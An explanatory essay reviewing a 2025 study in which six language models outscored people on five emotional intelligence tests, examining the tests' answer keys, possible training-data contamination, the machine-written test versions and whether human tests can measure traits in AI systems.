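# What Katja Schlegel's Emotional Intelligence Results for Language Models Show

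## The study, its results and its authors' conclusions

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, by Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro, appeared in the journal *Communications Psychology* on 21 May 2025. It reports how large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, performed on emotional intelligence tests that psychologists wrote for people. Six models averaged 81% on five of these tests, while the people who took the same tests in earlier studies averaged 56%. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of the five tests, which 467 people took alongside the originals.

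Schlegel is a senior lecturer in psychology at the University of Bern and builds tests of this kind. Her University of Geneva profile lists four she published with colleagues. The study used material from two of them, the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (2018) and the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (2019). Mortillaro, of the Swiss Center for Affective Sciences in Geneva, co-authored the 2019 test.

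The tests measure ability emotional intelligence (ability EI), which is skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions, as shown on tasks with right and wrong answers. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, contrast it with trait emotional intelligence, which researchers measure by asking people to describe themselves. Self-descriptions concern typical performance (what someone usually does), while ability tests are meant to measure maximal performance (what someone can do when trying their best).

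All five tests consist of written scenarios with a fixed list of responses, a format psychologists call a situational judgment test. They cover understanding emotions and managing them in oneself and others. None covers recognizing emotions from faces, voices or gestures, which is also part of ability EI.

### The five tests and their answer keys

The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) has 42 items, each two or three sentences long. In 36 of them, the test-taker reads about a situation and picks which of five emotions the person in it most likely feels. In the other six, the test-taker is given the emotion and picks its most likely cause. MacCann (2006) developed the test as doctoral work at the University of Sydney, reported in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*. To avoid depending on a vote among judges, MacCann based the answer key on the psychologist Ira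 Roseman's appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context*, list Roseman's seven dimensions of evaluation, which include whether the event suits the person's motives, what caused it, how certain it is and how unexpected it is. Particular combinations of these evaluations produce 17 distinct emotions.

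One item shows how the key works. The test-taker reads, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work", and must say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The event suits Alfonso, which rules out regret and sadness. It has already happened, which rules out hope, an emotion about things still uncertain. *Play-mirth theory*, a paper on humour, explains that appraisal theory ties joy to the presence of something rewarding and relief to the absence of something punishing. Alfonso has lost a source of unpleasantness but has not gained anything, so the answer is relief.

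Some items require finer distinctions between emotions. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which Kevin, after a few years in his job, learns "out of the blue" that he will receive a promotion. The correct answer is joy, and pride counts as wrong. In another item, which *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* reproduces, Xavier completes a difficult task on time and under budget, and the correct answer is pride. In appraisal theory, people feel pride only if they brought about the good outcome themselves, which is clear in Xavier's item but not in Kevin's. Many people would still feel proud of a promotion, so a high score on the STEU requires some sense of the theory's distinctions as well as common sense about feelings.

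The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) comes from the same thesis. Each of its 44 items describes someone in a situation that provokes anger, sadness or fear, at work or in private life, and the test-taker chooses the most effective of four actions. MacCann gathered the situations by interviewing 31 psychology students and 19 volunteers from the community, then drew the response options from what 99 people wrote when they read the resulting vignettes. The answers are based on the judgments of two expert panels, of twelve and six people, made up of emotion researchers, psychologists, therapists and life coaches. In one item, Connie loses contact with Wai-Hin, who shared her office for years and has taken a new job. The best answer is for Connie to contact Wai-Hin and arrange to catch up, but also make friends with the replacement. Yan and colleagues explain that researchers ordinarily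 weight each option by the share of experts who chose it, but Schlegel and colleagues gave the models one point for the best option and nothing for the others.

The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test has a section on mixed feelings, GEMOK-Blends, with 20 vignettes of about 100 to 140 words. Each describes a person who feels two emotions at once or one after the other, and the test-taker picks the pair of emotions that fits best. In a sample item, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. Her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the moment could last forever. The options include "joy and pride" and "happiness and pleasure". The vignettes give cues about how the person evaluates the event, what they feel, what they have an urge to do, how they express themselves and how their body reacts. The answer key comes from theory and from research on which cues go with which emotion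 words.

The remaining two tests are sections of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which deals with the workplace. GECo Regulation has 28 scenarios about the taker's own emotions. For each scenario, the taker reads four possible thoughts and picks the two closest to what they would think. Two of the four are adaptive and two are maladaptive, according to an established classification of cognitive coping strategies. In one scenario, the taker has just finished a very important project when their boss complains that other projects suffered. Accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied counts as acceptance, and recalling the client's praise counts as positive refocusing, both of which are adaptive. Deciding that the boss is always unfair counts as other-blame, which is maladaptive. The taker gets one point for picking both adaptive thoughts, half a point for picking one and zero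 for picking neither.

GECo Management has 20 scenarios about someone else's emotions, with five courses of action in each. In one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test taker has a meeting. The five actions correspond to the five styles in conflict management theory: accommodation, collaboration, compromise, competing and avoidance. Under the theory, the appropriate style depends on circumstances such as the time available. Each style is the right answer in four scenarios, so a test taker who always chose accommodation would score 20%.

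### Procedure and scores

The six models were ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Copilot 365 from Microsoft, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic and DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Schlegel and colleagues tested them in December 2024 and January 2025. They pasted in the original instructions with as many items as the character limit allowed (10,000 characters for Copilot) and put the remaining items in further prompts. Each model took each test ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, for a total of 300 runs.

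Their preregistration, the plan that researchers file before collecting data, provided only for ChatGPT-4 to take each test once. They added the other five models and the repeated runs later. These additions matter little for the direction of the result, because all six models beat the human average on every test.

For the human comparison, the authors used averages that the tests' developers had published rather than testing a new group. Those averages came from 112 Australian undergraduates for the STEM, 200 for the STEU, 180 online workers for GEMOK-Blends, and 149 students and university staff for the two GECo sections.

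| Test | Items | Mean of the six models | Lowest and highest model | Human mean | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 44 | 0.78 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| STEU | 42 | 0.78 | 0.72–0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| GECo Regulation | 28 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| GECo Management | 20 | 0.75 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The scores in the guessing column depend on each test's format. The score is high for GECo Regulation because two random picks out of four include one adaptive thought on average, which earns half a point. The human mean of 0.56 on that test is therefore not far above chance.

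Across all five tests, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 0.84, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 0.76. The gap between models and people ranged from 18 percentage points on the STEU and GEMOK-Blends to 30 on the two GECo sections. In standard deviations, the gap ranged from 1.1 on GEMOK-Blends to 4.1 on the STEM, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Each model's scores varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.07 over its ten attempts at each test.

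The authors also checked whether the same items were hard for models and people. They compared 105 items, using the published short forms of the STEM and STEU. The six models' results agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the models' success rates and people's was 0.46. Items that were easy for people tended to be easy for the models too, but human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' results.

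Other teams have also found high scores on the STEU. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored above the typical human level. Fang and colleagues, a group at Amazon, tested 15 models on a version that left out nine items whose answers might depend on a person's background. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% on that version.

Newer models have since replaced all six that Schlegel and her co-authors tested. By May 2026, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) had evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The 81% comes from systems from the end of 2024, so it provides little evidence of how high a current model would score.

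### What the authors conclude

Schlegel and colleagues mainly conclude that language models can produce responses "consistent with accurate knowledge about human emotions" and about how people regulate them. They do not write that the models have emotions. They go further in less formal texts. Their summary for a general audience, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, credits the models with "a robust understanding of emotional cues", at least in structured settings, and Mortillaro says in the press release that models "have emotional knowledge".

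The authors conclude from the scores that ChatGPT-4 "at least fulfills the aspect of cognitive empathy". Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels and why, from affective empathy, which is sharing that feeling. The authors base their conclusion on the fact that ability EI tests reward accurate reasoning about emotions, their causes and their management, which is close to what other researchers call cognitive empathy. The conclusion also depends on the tests measuring the same thing in a model as in a person. The authors find some support for this in the item correlation of 0.46, which suggests to them that models and people may use the cues in the text in a similar way. They also count it in the models' favour that ChatGPT-4 could write usable test items as well as answer existing ones.

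Developers already build chatbots for health care, education and customer service, where users are often upset. A system that could not tell relief from joy, or a helpful reaction from a harmful one, would lack something it needs for that work. This argument makes emotional knowledge necessary for such work, but not sufficient, and the authors call the models a "promising resource". The press release, AlphaGalileo's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, adds the condition that experts use and supervise such systems.

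The authors see two advantages that language models have over people. First, a person judges an emotional situation from individual knowledge and experience, while a model draws on an enormous body of text, which the authors think may make errors less likely. Second, they argue that models can perform at their best in every interaction because they do not tire or have moods. People often know how to respond well but fail to because they are tired, in a bad mood, busy with something else or unwilling. Some even misread a partner's thoughts on purpose when the truth would threaten the relationship, which is called motivated inaccuracy.

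The narrow spread over ten runs supports the claim about constancy, but only for a model that gets the same prompt each time. Fang and colleagues added a description of the user to each model's instructions, as a chatbot with long-term memory would, and then gave it the STEU. The items are about invented people, so the user's background should have made no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% to 80.1% when the user was well off and well connected, and to 77.4% when the user was disadvantaged. Llama 3.2 90B, a model from Meta, fell from 84.9% to 64.9% and 62.2% respectively. Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse.

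The paper closes by suggesting that its results support the view of language models as strong candidates for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Five multiple-choice tests in one domain are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the rest of the paper's argument does not depend on it.

### The limits they name

The first limitation Schlegel and colleagues discuss is that the tests are artificial. Each vignette is complete and consistent, and one of the listed responses is correct. In conversation, people leave things out, contradict themselves and expect others to infer what they mean. A good listener also remembers what someone said earlier and knows something of their history. The authors call for research on whether models can use such context over a long exchange, since most studies, like theirs, rely on isolated prompts.

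They add that small changes in wording can worsen a model's performance, and cite work in which trivial alterations to puzzles about other people's beliefs led models to fail. Larger changes to the prompt have affected scores on the STEU itself. Croissant, Schofield and colleagues (2023), in *An Appraisal-Based Chain-Of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents*, gave the 42 items to GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in three ways. With each item on its own, after one worked example, the model solved 24 (57%). When the prompt also contained all the earlier items and the model's answers to them, it solved 31 (74%). When the model had to describe how the person would evaluate the situation before choosing, it solved 35 (83%). The human mean on this test is 60%, so the same model scored slightly below people or far above them depending on the prompt. Schlegel and her co-authors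 pasted in many items at once, so their procedure most resembles the one that gave 74%.

Another limit is cultural, because the tests come from Australia and Switzerland and the models learned mostly from Western text. Norms for showing and managing emotion differ between societies, so a response that is right in Sydney may be wrong elsewhere. There is some evidence that the STEU and STEM work better in other cultures than this might suggest. Yan and colleagues gave translated short forms to 904 employees of a Chinese technology company and found proportions of correct answers similar to those in earlier studies. Employees with higher scores also tended to have greater job satisfaction and better ratings from supervisors. But these were young, mostly college-educated office workers, and the researchers kept the Western answer key, so the study can't show whether a model would give good advice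 in a Chinese family.

The authors acknowledge that nobody can see how the models arrive at their answers, which makes it hard to predict what a new version will do. A change in architecture or training data might make performance worse. But newer models have done better than older ones on tests of reasoning about false beliefs, and the authors think emotional intelligence may improve in the same way, as a by-product of better language skills.

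The study offers no evidence about affective empathy, because none of the five tests measures it. The authors argue that many applications do not need it. A chatbot can give sound advice and help a person feel heard whether or not it feels anything.

The paper's limitations section does not discuss contamination, the possibility that the models' training data included test items or their answers and that some of the 81% score reflects recall.

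## Whether the models remembered the tests

Developers train language models mostly on text from the web, where much of the material for these tests has been available for years. MacCann and Roberts, in *Supplemental Material for New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence*, posted every item of the STEU and the STEM online to accompany their 2008 article in *Emotion*. The file prints the correct STEU answers in bold and gives the experts' average rating for each STEM option, along with the share of experts who chose it. Austin (2010), in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, described both tests and their scoring keys as freely available, unlike the leading commercial test, whose publisher scores it and keeps the key. The GEMOK-Blends items are also in an online supplement, which Schlegel and colleagues describe only as an item list.

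The theories behind the answer keys are even easier to find. Roseman's appraisal theory, the coping strategies behind GECo Regulation and the five conflict styles behind GECo Management were all published in 2001 or earlier. Comparing 81% with 56% may therefore mean comparing models trained on the questions, the answers and the theories behind them with people who had never seen the questions.

A model could reach a correct answer in three ways. It may have memorized the test item about Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor along with its answer, "relief", in which case the score measures recall. It may have learned from psychology texts that relief follows when something unpleasant stops, and applied that rule to Alfonso. Or it may be able to work out what someone would feel in a situation unlike any it has read about. Only the first way counts as contamination. Whether knowing the theory amounts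 to emotional intelligence is a separate question.

The models had a good chance to recall the tests, because they received the original items and instructions word for word. The original STEM instructions begin "In this test", although Mortillaro says in The Star's *Are you more emotionally intelligent than an AI chatbot?* that the team "didn't even say this is part of a test". The STEU's theory is also fairly easy to pick up from its items. One asks what a person feels when "an unwanted situation becomes less likely or stops altogether", and the same rule solves Alfonso's item and another about a neighbour who moves away.

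### What the scores suggest

If the models relied on stored answers, their lead over people should be largest on the tests whose answers are easiest to find, but it was largest on the two GECo subtests, at 30 percentage points each, compared with 26 on the STEM and 18 on the STEU and GEMOK-Blends. Schlegel and colleagues say that copyright prevents them from printing the GECo Regulation items. The models also got more than a fifth of the STEM and STEU items wrong, though the answers had been online for 16 years. ChatGPT-4 had its lowest score, 72%, on the STEU.

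The human average on the STEM may be misleading, however. In the paper's later studies, 90 people averaged 0.69 on a short form of the STEM, while the 2008 average on the full test was 0.52. The difference may come partly from the choice of items and partly from the usual practice of weighting options by the experts' choices. With the published weights, someone who always picked the experts' favourite option would average only 0.73. If the 2008 average came from this method, the models' true lead on the STEM is smaller than 26 points.

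The models also outscore the new volunteers on the other three tests that both groups took in the same form, by 17 points on GEMOK-Blends, 21 on GECo Management and 32 on GECo Regulation.

This counts against simple recall but does not rule it out, because copyrighted text can still be posted online. For example, anyone can read the STEM and STEU items on a page that carries a request to respect the American Psychological Association's copyright. Copies of the GECo items could also have been posted online and reached the training data.

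The tests also differ in that the GECo asks people what they would think or do, while the STEM instructions tell them to choose the most effective response, which is "not necessarily" what they would do. A person who admits to brooding after criticism loses points on GECo Regulation, even if they know brooding is unhelpful. A model has no such habits to report, so it could have a larger lead on the GECo than on the STEM without having seen either test.

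Results from an older model provide more direct evidence against recall. In the experiment by Croissant and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did far better on the STEU when it first had to describe how the person would evaluate the situation. A model that had memorised the answers should not have needed that step. But GPT-3.5 was not one of the six models in the main study, and newer models may have memorised more.

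### The tests ChatGPT-4 wrote

The best evidence Schlegel and her colleagues offer that the models did more than recall the tests is that ChatGPT-4 could write new ones. In the conversation where it had first taken each test, they gave it the correct answers to the items it had missed, then asked it to write new items and specify the correct answers. They revised their prompts until the new items met the formal requirements of the originals, such as the right mix of strategies among the options.

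ChatGPT-4 had between 20 and 44 examples to work from, so it did not need to remember any from training. Writing new items takes more than repeating stored answers, but the new items don't show whether ChatGPT-4 worked from the theory or extended the pattern in the examples. The other five models did not attempt this task.

Schlegel and her colleagues checked whether ChatGPT-4 had only reworded the original test scenarios. They recruited 434 people in Britain and the United States to compare its 105 new scenarios with the originals from the same test, which made 3,174 pairs. Six to eight people rated each pair from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). The instructions reserved "very similar" for situations that were almost identical apart from wording and names. Thirteen new scenarios (12%) scored 5 or more against at least one original.

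The STEM had the highest share, at five of 18. In one of these scenarios, Karen feels lonely after her favourite co-worker transfers to another branch. Raters scored its similarity to the item about Connie and Wai-Hin at 6.4. None of the 20 scenarios for GECo Management reached 5.

These ratings support the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 did not simply paraphrase. But the raters saw only the scenarios, so the study can't show how much of the response options ChatGPT-4 borrowed. Two scenarios can also look different but require the same reasoning, as the items about Alfonso's supervisor and the departing neighbour do.

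Five further studies, with 467 people in total, tested how well the new items worked. Each person took the original and new versions of one test, a vocabulary test and a second emotional intelligence test, without knowing that a machine had written the new version. The studies used short forms of the STEM and STEU, called STEM-B and STEU-B.

The table includes Cronbach's alpha, which measures a test's reliability by how consistently its items separate high scorers from low scorers. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

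| Test | Mean score, original | Mean score, new | Alpha, original | Alpha, new | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM-B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| STEU-B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| GECo Regulation | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GECo Management | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| All five | 0.62 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.46 |

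The overall averages of 0.62 and 0.63 are almost equal because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The new STEM-B was so easy that people got 93% right, which leaves little room to tell a skilled person from an average one. The new GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the original. ChatGPT-4 decided which answers counted as correct, so a score on a new test is the rate at which people agreed with ChatGPT-4. On several of the new GEMOK-Blends items, only a few people chose the answer it had marked as correct. Those items may be difficult, or ChatGPT-4 may have been wrong.

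The new STEU-B has the weakest reliability, with an alpha of 0.11. The original's alpha was also low, at 0.41, and Austin had found 0.48 for the full STEU in 2010. Schlegel and colleagues call the difference between the two versions significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.098 after correction for multiple comparisons, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Alpha may also understate the reliability of a test whose items cover many emotions. In classical test theory, two tests with reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.11 should correlate at no more than about 0.21, but the two versions correlated at 0.42.

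The old and new versions of the tests correlate at 0.46 on average, which suggests that they measure related things. GECo Regulation raises that average considerably, since the other four range from 0.27 to 0.42.

Failing to find a difference between two tests does not show that they are the same, so Schlegel and her colleagues also tested whether any difference was too small to matter. They set the limit at 0.2 standard deviations for averages and 0.15 for correlations. They could show equivalence only for difficulty, and not for clarity, realism, variety of content, internal consistency, or the correlations with vocabulary and with the second emotional intelligence test.

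Most of these differences were small. People rated the new tests slightly higher for clarity (82.1 against 81.0 out of 100) and realism (80.8 against 79.6). Clarity probably should have passed, because its 95% confidence interval, from -0.17 to 0.01 standard deviations, is entirely within the limit. The published test statistic fits a limit of 0.2 points on the 100-point scale, far stricter than the stated limit. The original tests had a higher average correlation with the second emotional intelligence test, 0.32 against 0.24, which is modest evidence that they measure the trait better.

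In the University of Geneva's press release, Schlegel says the new tests proved "as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests". That is fair for clarity and realism on average, though people found the new GEMOK-Blends worse on both. It is too strong for reliability, which was higher in the new GECo Regulation than in the original but close to zero in the new STEU-B. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* goes further and says that solving and writing such tests "reflects a high level of conceptual understanding". The paper is more cautious about the tests. It recommends ChatGPT-4 for a first pool of items and says test developers still need pilot and validation studies to weed out bad ones.

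### How to check for contamination

Schlegel and colleagues report no direct check of whether the tests were in the models' training data. Any discussion of this with the referees would be in the peer review file that the journal published with the paper.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) shows how researchers can check whether models remember a test. It examines MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. Its criticism concerns benchmarks of that kind, not emotional intelligence tests, but one of its six models, DeepSeek V3, was also tested in the emotional intelligence study.

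They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged the 13.8% for which the search results contained both more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. Finding a question online shows only that a model could have read it, so they also tested the models themselves.

They had GPT-4o reword 100 questions without changing the knowledge needed to answer them. When the new wording described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The results by subject imply a larger fall, of 11.5 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Only GPT-4o did not lose accuracy on these versions, so some of the fall may come from faults in its rewording.

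For the last check, the researchers hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct and asked it to write the missing one. Even someone who knows the subject has little basis for guessing the exact words of a wrong option. DeepSeek V3 reproduced 19.9% of the hidden options word for word, and the six models averaged 14.2%.

Reddy M and Karmakar also report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions. That figure includes cases where a model only filled in one missing word of the question, which a fluent reader can often do from context.

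A fall of 7 points, or even the 14.6 points that the two worst-affected models lost, would not erase an 18-point lead on the STEU. The fall could be larger on the STEU, since the whole test is online in a single file. It could also be smaller, because the bold type that marks the answers usually disappears when software converts a document to plain text.

Researchers could run similar checks on the emotional intelligence tests, although the STEU would be harder to check. Its options are mostly single emotion words, which are easy to guess, and a small change to a scenario can change the correct emotion. The STEM is better suited because its wrong options are whole phrases. Asking a model for the STEM's expert figures would be an even better check. For Connie's best option, the experts' average rating was 5.6 and the share who chose it was 0.917. No theory of emotion predicts those numbers,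 so a model that reproduced them for many items would almost certainly have seen the answer key.

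## What a test score can show about a machine

If the six models worked out all their answers and recalled none, their score of 81% shows that they can solve most of these 154 multiple-choice items. Whether it also shows emotional intelligence depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the intended trait in the population that takes it.

An applicant's answer to a question about how Alfonso feels when his supervisor leaves is useful to an employer only because people who do well on such items tend to do well at other things. Psychologists have some evidence for this tendency. In one of the studies by Schlegel and colleagues, people's scores on the short STEU correlated at 0.45 with GEMOK-Blends and at 0.37 with vocabulary. In another of Schlegel's studies, the two emotion tests correlated at only 0.20. Among the Chinese employees whom Yan and colleagues tested, higher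 scorers tended to get better ratings from their supervisors. These links are loose, but they allow a cautious guess about how someone will do outside the test.

All of this evidence comes from people, and a model's skills may not go together in the same way. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Victoria Williams and Benjamin Rosman gave the STEU to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.73, slightly above a group of psychology students in Sydney. It also got full marks on stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings. But on a test of recognising emotions from images of eyes, it averaged about 0.40, while master's students in Milan averaged 0.67. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the Sydney students on the STEU but recognised only 6% of the happy eyes. GPT-4o did well on both tests, so a model can have both skills, but no one could have known from the STEU scores alone which models had both.

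### The argument against using human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, which first appeared in July 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it had died.

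Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. They define a trait, write items that should reflect it, give the items to a sample from a particular population and check that the answers vary together as the theory predicts. The score then has meaning for that population. Language models were not part of that population, so the items may relate to the trait differently in a model, or not at all. The trait may also be a poor way to describe a model, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives.

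Researchers can test whether the items work in the same way for both groups. In the standard model that Sühr and colleagues use, a test-taker's score on item *i* is

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*

Here ξ is the test-taker's level of the trait, α*ᵢ* is the item's baseline, λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε*ᵢ* is noise. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ξ have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for this before comparing groups such as men and women or speakers of different languages. If measurement invariance does not hold between people and models, a higher total for the models does not necessarily mean they have more of the trait.

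Sühr and colleagues make this argument about intelligence and personality tests, and it applies most strongly to self-report questionnaires. Williams and Rosman also gave their models one of these, the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. Undergraduates scored about 45, GPT-4o scored 14, and five of the eleven models scored exactly 0. Half of the questionnaire's statements describe indifference and are scored in reverse, so a genuine 0 would require the most callous answer to every statement. Williams and Rosman interpret the low scores as low affective empathy, but the scores more likely reflect how developers train chatbots to talk about themselves, or answers that did not fit the scoring.

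Tests with right answers are less open to this objection. A model can get an average personality score by repeating one option, because reverse-scored items cancel out the others, but no similar shortcut yields 78% on the STEU. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can reveal something about what models can do, but they object to inferring a humanlike trait from the score.

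A good reply to the heart-rate comparison is that a pulse is a physical event, while ability EI is a skill. The tests have never required anyone to feel anything. A person who picks the best action for Connie gets the point whether or not they care about her. On this functional view, a model has the skill if it reliably does what the skill involves. Even some critics of the current tests accept this view. In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) assume that AI systems feel nothing but still credit them with degrees of "functional EI", which consists of sensing emotional cues, explaining them, responding well and adapting over time. Inflection AI, which funded the paper, makes the chatbot Pi and so had a commercial interest in how people judge emotional skill in machines.

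Schlegel and colleagues' one piece of evidence that the items work similarly for models and people is a correlation of 0.46 between the two groups' success rates across 105 items. If the correlation had been near zero, the models would probably have been solving the items in a way unrelated to how people do. But full measurement invariance would normally produce a much higher correlation. Noise in the models' answers can't explain much of the gap, because the six models agreed closely with one another. Items can also be hard for both groups for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as a vague scenario or two options that are nearly synonyms. A proper check would need item-level answers from many different models, and six are too few for the usual methods.

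### What the answer keys leave out

In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Schlegel and her co-authors give an example item about Alex, who is walking home from work and suddenly feels fear. The test-taker must choose the most likely cause from forgotten office keys, laughter, a dog barking behind a fence, and footsteps in a dark alley. The right answer is the footsteps, and ruling out the others makes it easy to find. Without a list, a friend on the phone with Alex would have to think of possible causes or ask.

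Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Elyoseph and colleagues in which ChatGPT-3.5 described in its own words how characters in short scenes would feel, rather than choosing from a list, and scored above the general population. So the multiple-choice format probably does not account for the whole result, though describing an invented character's feelings is still easier than finding out a real person's.

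A more serious difficulty is that some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable. Dalal and colleagues (2025) gave the STEU to language models and then asked people to rate how plausible some of the incorrect answers were. According to Parks and colleagues, the ratings showed that some of these answers may reflect sensible readings of the situation. That is unsurprising for items like Kevin's promotion, where the key accepts joy and rejects pride. A STEU score measures agreement with Roseman's theory, so a model may fall short of 100% by giving answers that depart from the theory but are still reasonable.

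This suggests that 78% understates the models' skill, but the students' 60% average may understate theirs too. If many of the students' errors were also plausible, part of the gap between the groups reflects how closely they follow one theory, which the models could have picked up from psychology texts. Dalal's team rated only the models' answers, so their study can't show how much of the gap would remain if plausible answers also earned credit.

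The answer key may also suit people from some backgrounds better than others. Before Fang and colleagues used the STEU and the STEM, they asked nine annotators to flag items whose best answer might reasonably vary with a person's background. They dropped every item that at least two annotators had flagged, which removed nine items from each test, or about a fifth of the total. That is a large share for tests that are supposed to have one right answer per item, although two out of nine is a low threshold and the annotators were judging whether answers might vary rather than measuring whether they did.

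Parks and colleagues make a broader case against the existing tests. They reviewed a dozen or so ways of evaluating emotional skill in AI, including Dalal's use of the STEU, and found that most share the same faults:

- They use only text, although people also show emotion through their voice, face and timing. Parks and colleagues argue that a text-only test measures a different construct, which they call "linguistic affective competence".
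- They score one answer to one prompt, so they miss skills that take several turns, such as repairing a misstep.
- They rest on Western assumptions about how people show emotion.

Parks and colleagues add that the STEU rewards naming the right emotion but doesn't measure whether any resulting action would help or harm. That is true of the STEU, but two of the other tests Schlegel and colleagues used, the STEM and GECo Management, are about choosing actions. The complaint about text matters less for a chatbot that people only type to, and Parks and colleagues say that evaluators should compare systems within the channels those systems support. The other two complaints apply to all five tests, and Schlegel and colleagues name similar limits in their paper.

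Parks and colleagues also want tests to reward helping people and to fail unsafe answers automatically. They consider someone who reads emotions accurately to exploit people less emotionally intelligent than someone who uses the same skill for mutual benefit. None of the five tests could distinguish between the two, because a skilled manipulator would also know the right answers. Psychologists who define emotional intelligence as an ability would say that the tests shouldn't distinguish between them, and that kindness is a separate trait. Both the ability and kindness matter when deciding whether to let a chatbot talk to distressed users.

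### The human average

Even if the tests measured the same thing in people and language models, the human average of 56% would be a weak benchmark because most of the people tested were young and at university. The 112 who took the STEM were a subset of the 200 undergraduates who took the STEU, and the GECo group had an average age of 22. Only GEMOK-Blends had an older sample, online workers with an average age of 36.

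Other groups of people have scored higher than the validation samples. The Sydney psychology students in *Heartificial Intelligence* averaged 0.71 on the STEU, 11 points above the undergraduates in the validation study. The six models' lead on that test falls from 18 points to 7 when they are compared with the Sydney students, and ChatGPT-4 scored about the same as those students, at 0.72. The online volunteers whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited later also did better on the short STEM than the original students had on the full test. None of these groups was made up of counsellors or nurses, who would be the natural comparison for a chatbot in health care.

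The averages are also harder to interpret because guessing alone yields 50% on GECo Regulation but only 20 to 25% on the other tests. The first two columns of figures below correct for this by rescaling each group's published average so that 0% is the guessing score and 100% is a perfect score.

| Test | People, corrected for guessing | Models, corrected for guessing | Published effect size | Gap in human standard deviations |
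|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 36% | 71% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| STEU | 50% | 73% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 59% | 81% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GECo Regulation | 12% | 72% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| GECo Management | 31% | 69% | 1.9 | 1.7 |

People were not guessing on GECo Regulation, even though the 12% result makes it look as if they hardly understood the test. Random choices on 28 items would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.05, but the actual standard deviation was 0.11. In the later online sample, the test had a reliability of 0.76, the highest of the five original tests, which random answers could not produce. Some people consistently chose adaptive thoughts and others maladaptive ones. The result was low because they were describing their habits, and the average person's habits are mixed.

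This makes the instructions important, because people taking the GECo are asked what they would think or do. Schlegel and colleagues write that the models received the original instructions, "i.e., to choose the correct response option". Choosing the correct option is a different task from saying what you would think or do, and the article does not include the prompts that would show which one the models got. If they had to find the correct option, the study compared the models' maximal performance with people's typical performance. If they had to say what they would think or do, their answers don't describe actual habits, since a model has no boss or working day. Either way, the 30-point leads on the GECo are weak evidence on whether models know more than people about handling emotions. Researchers could find out by asking a new group of people to pick the most helpful responses.

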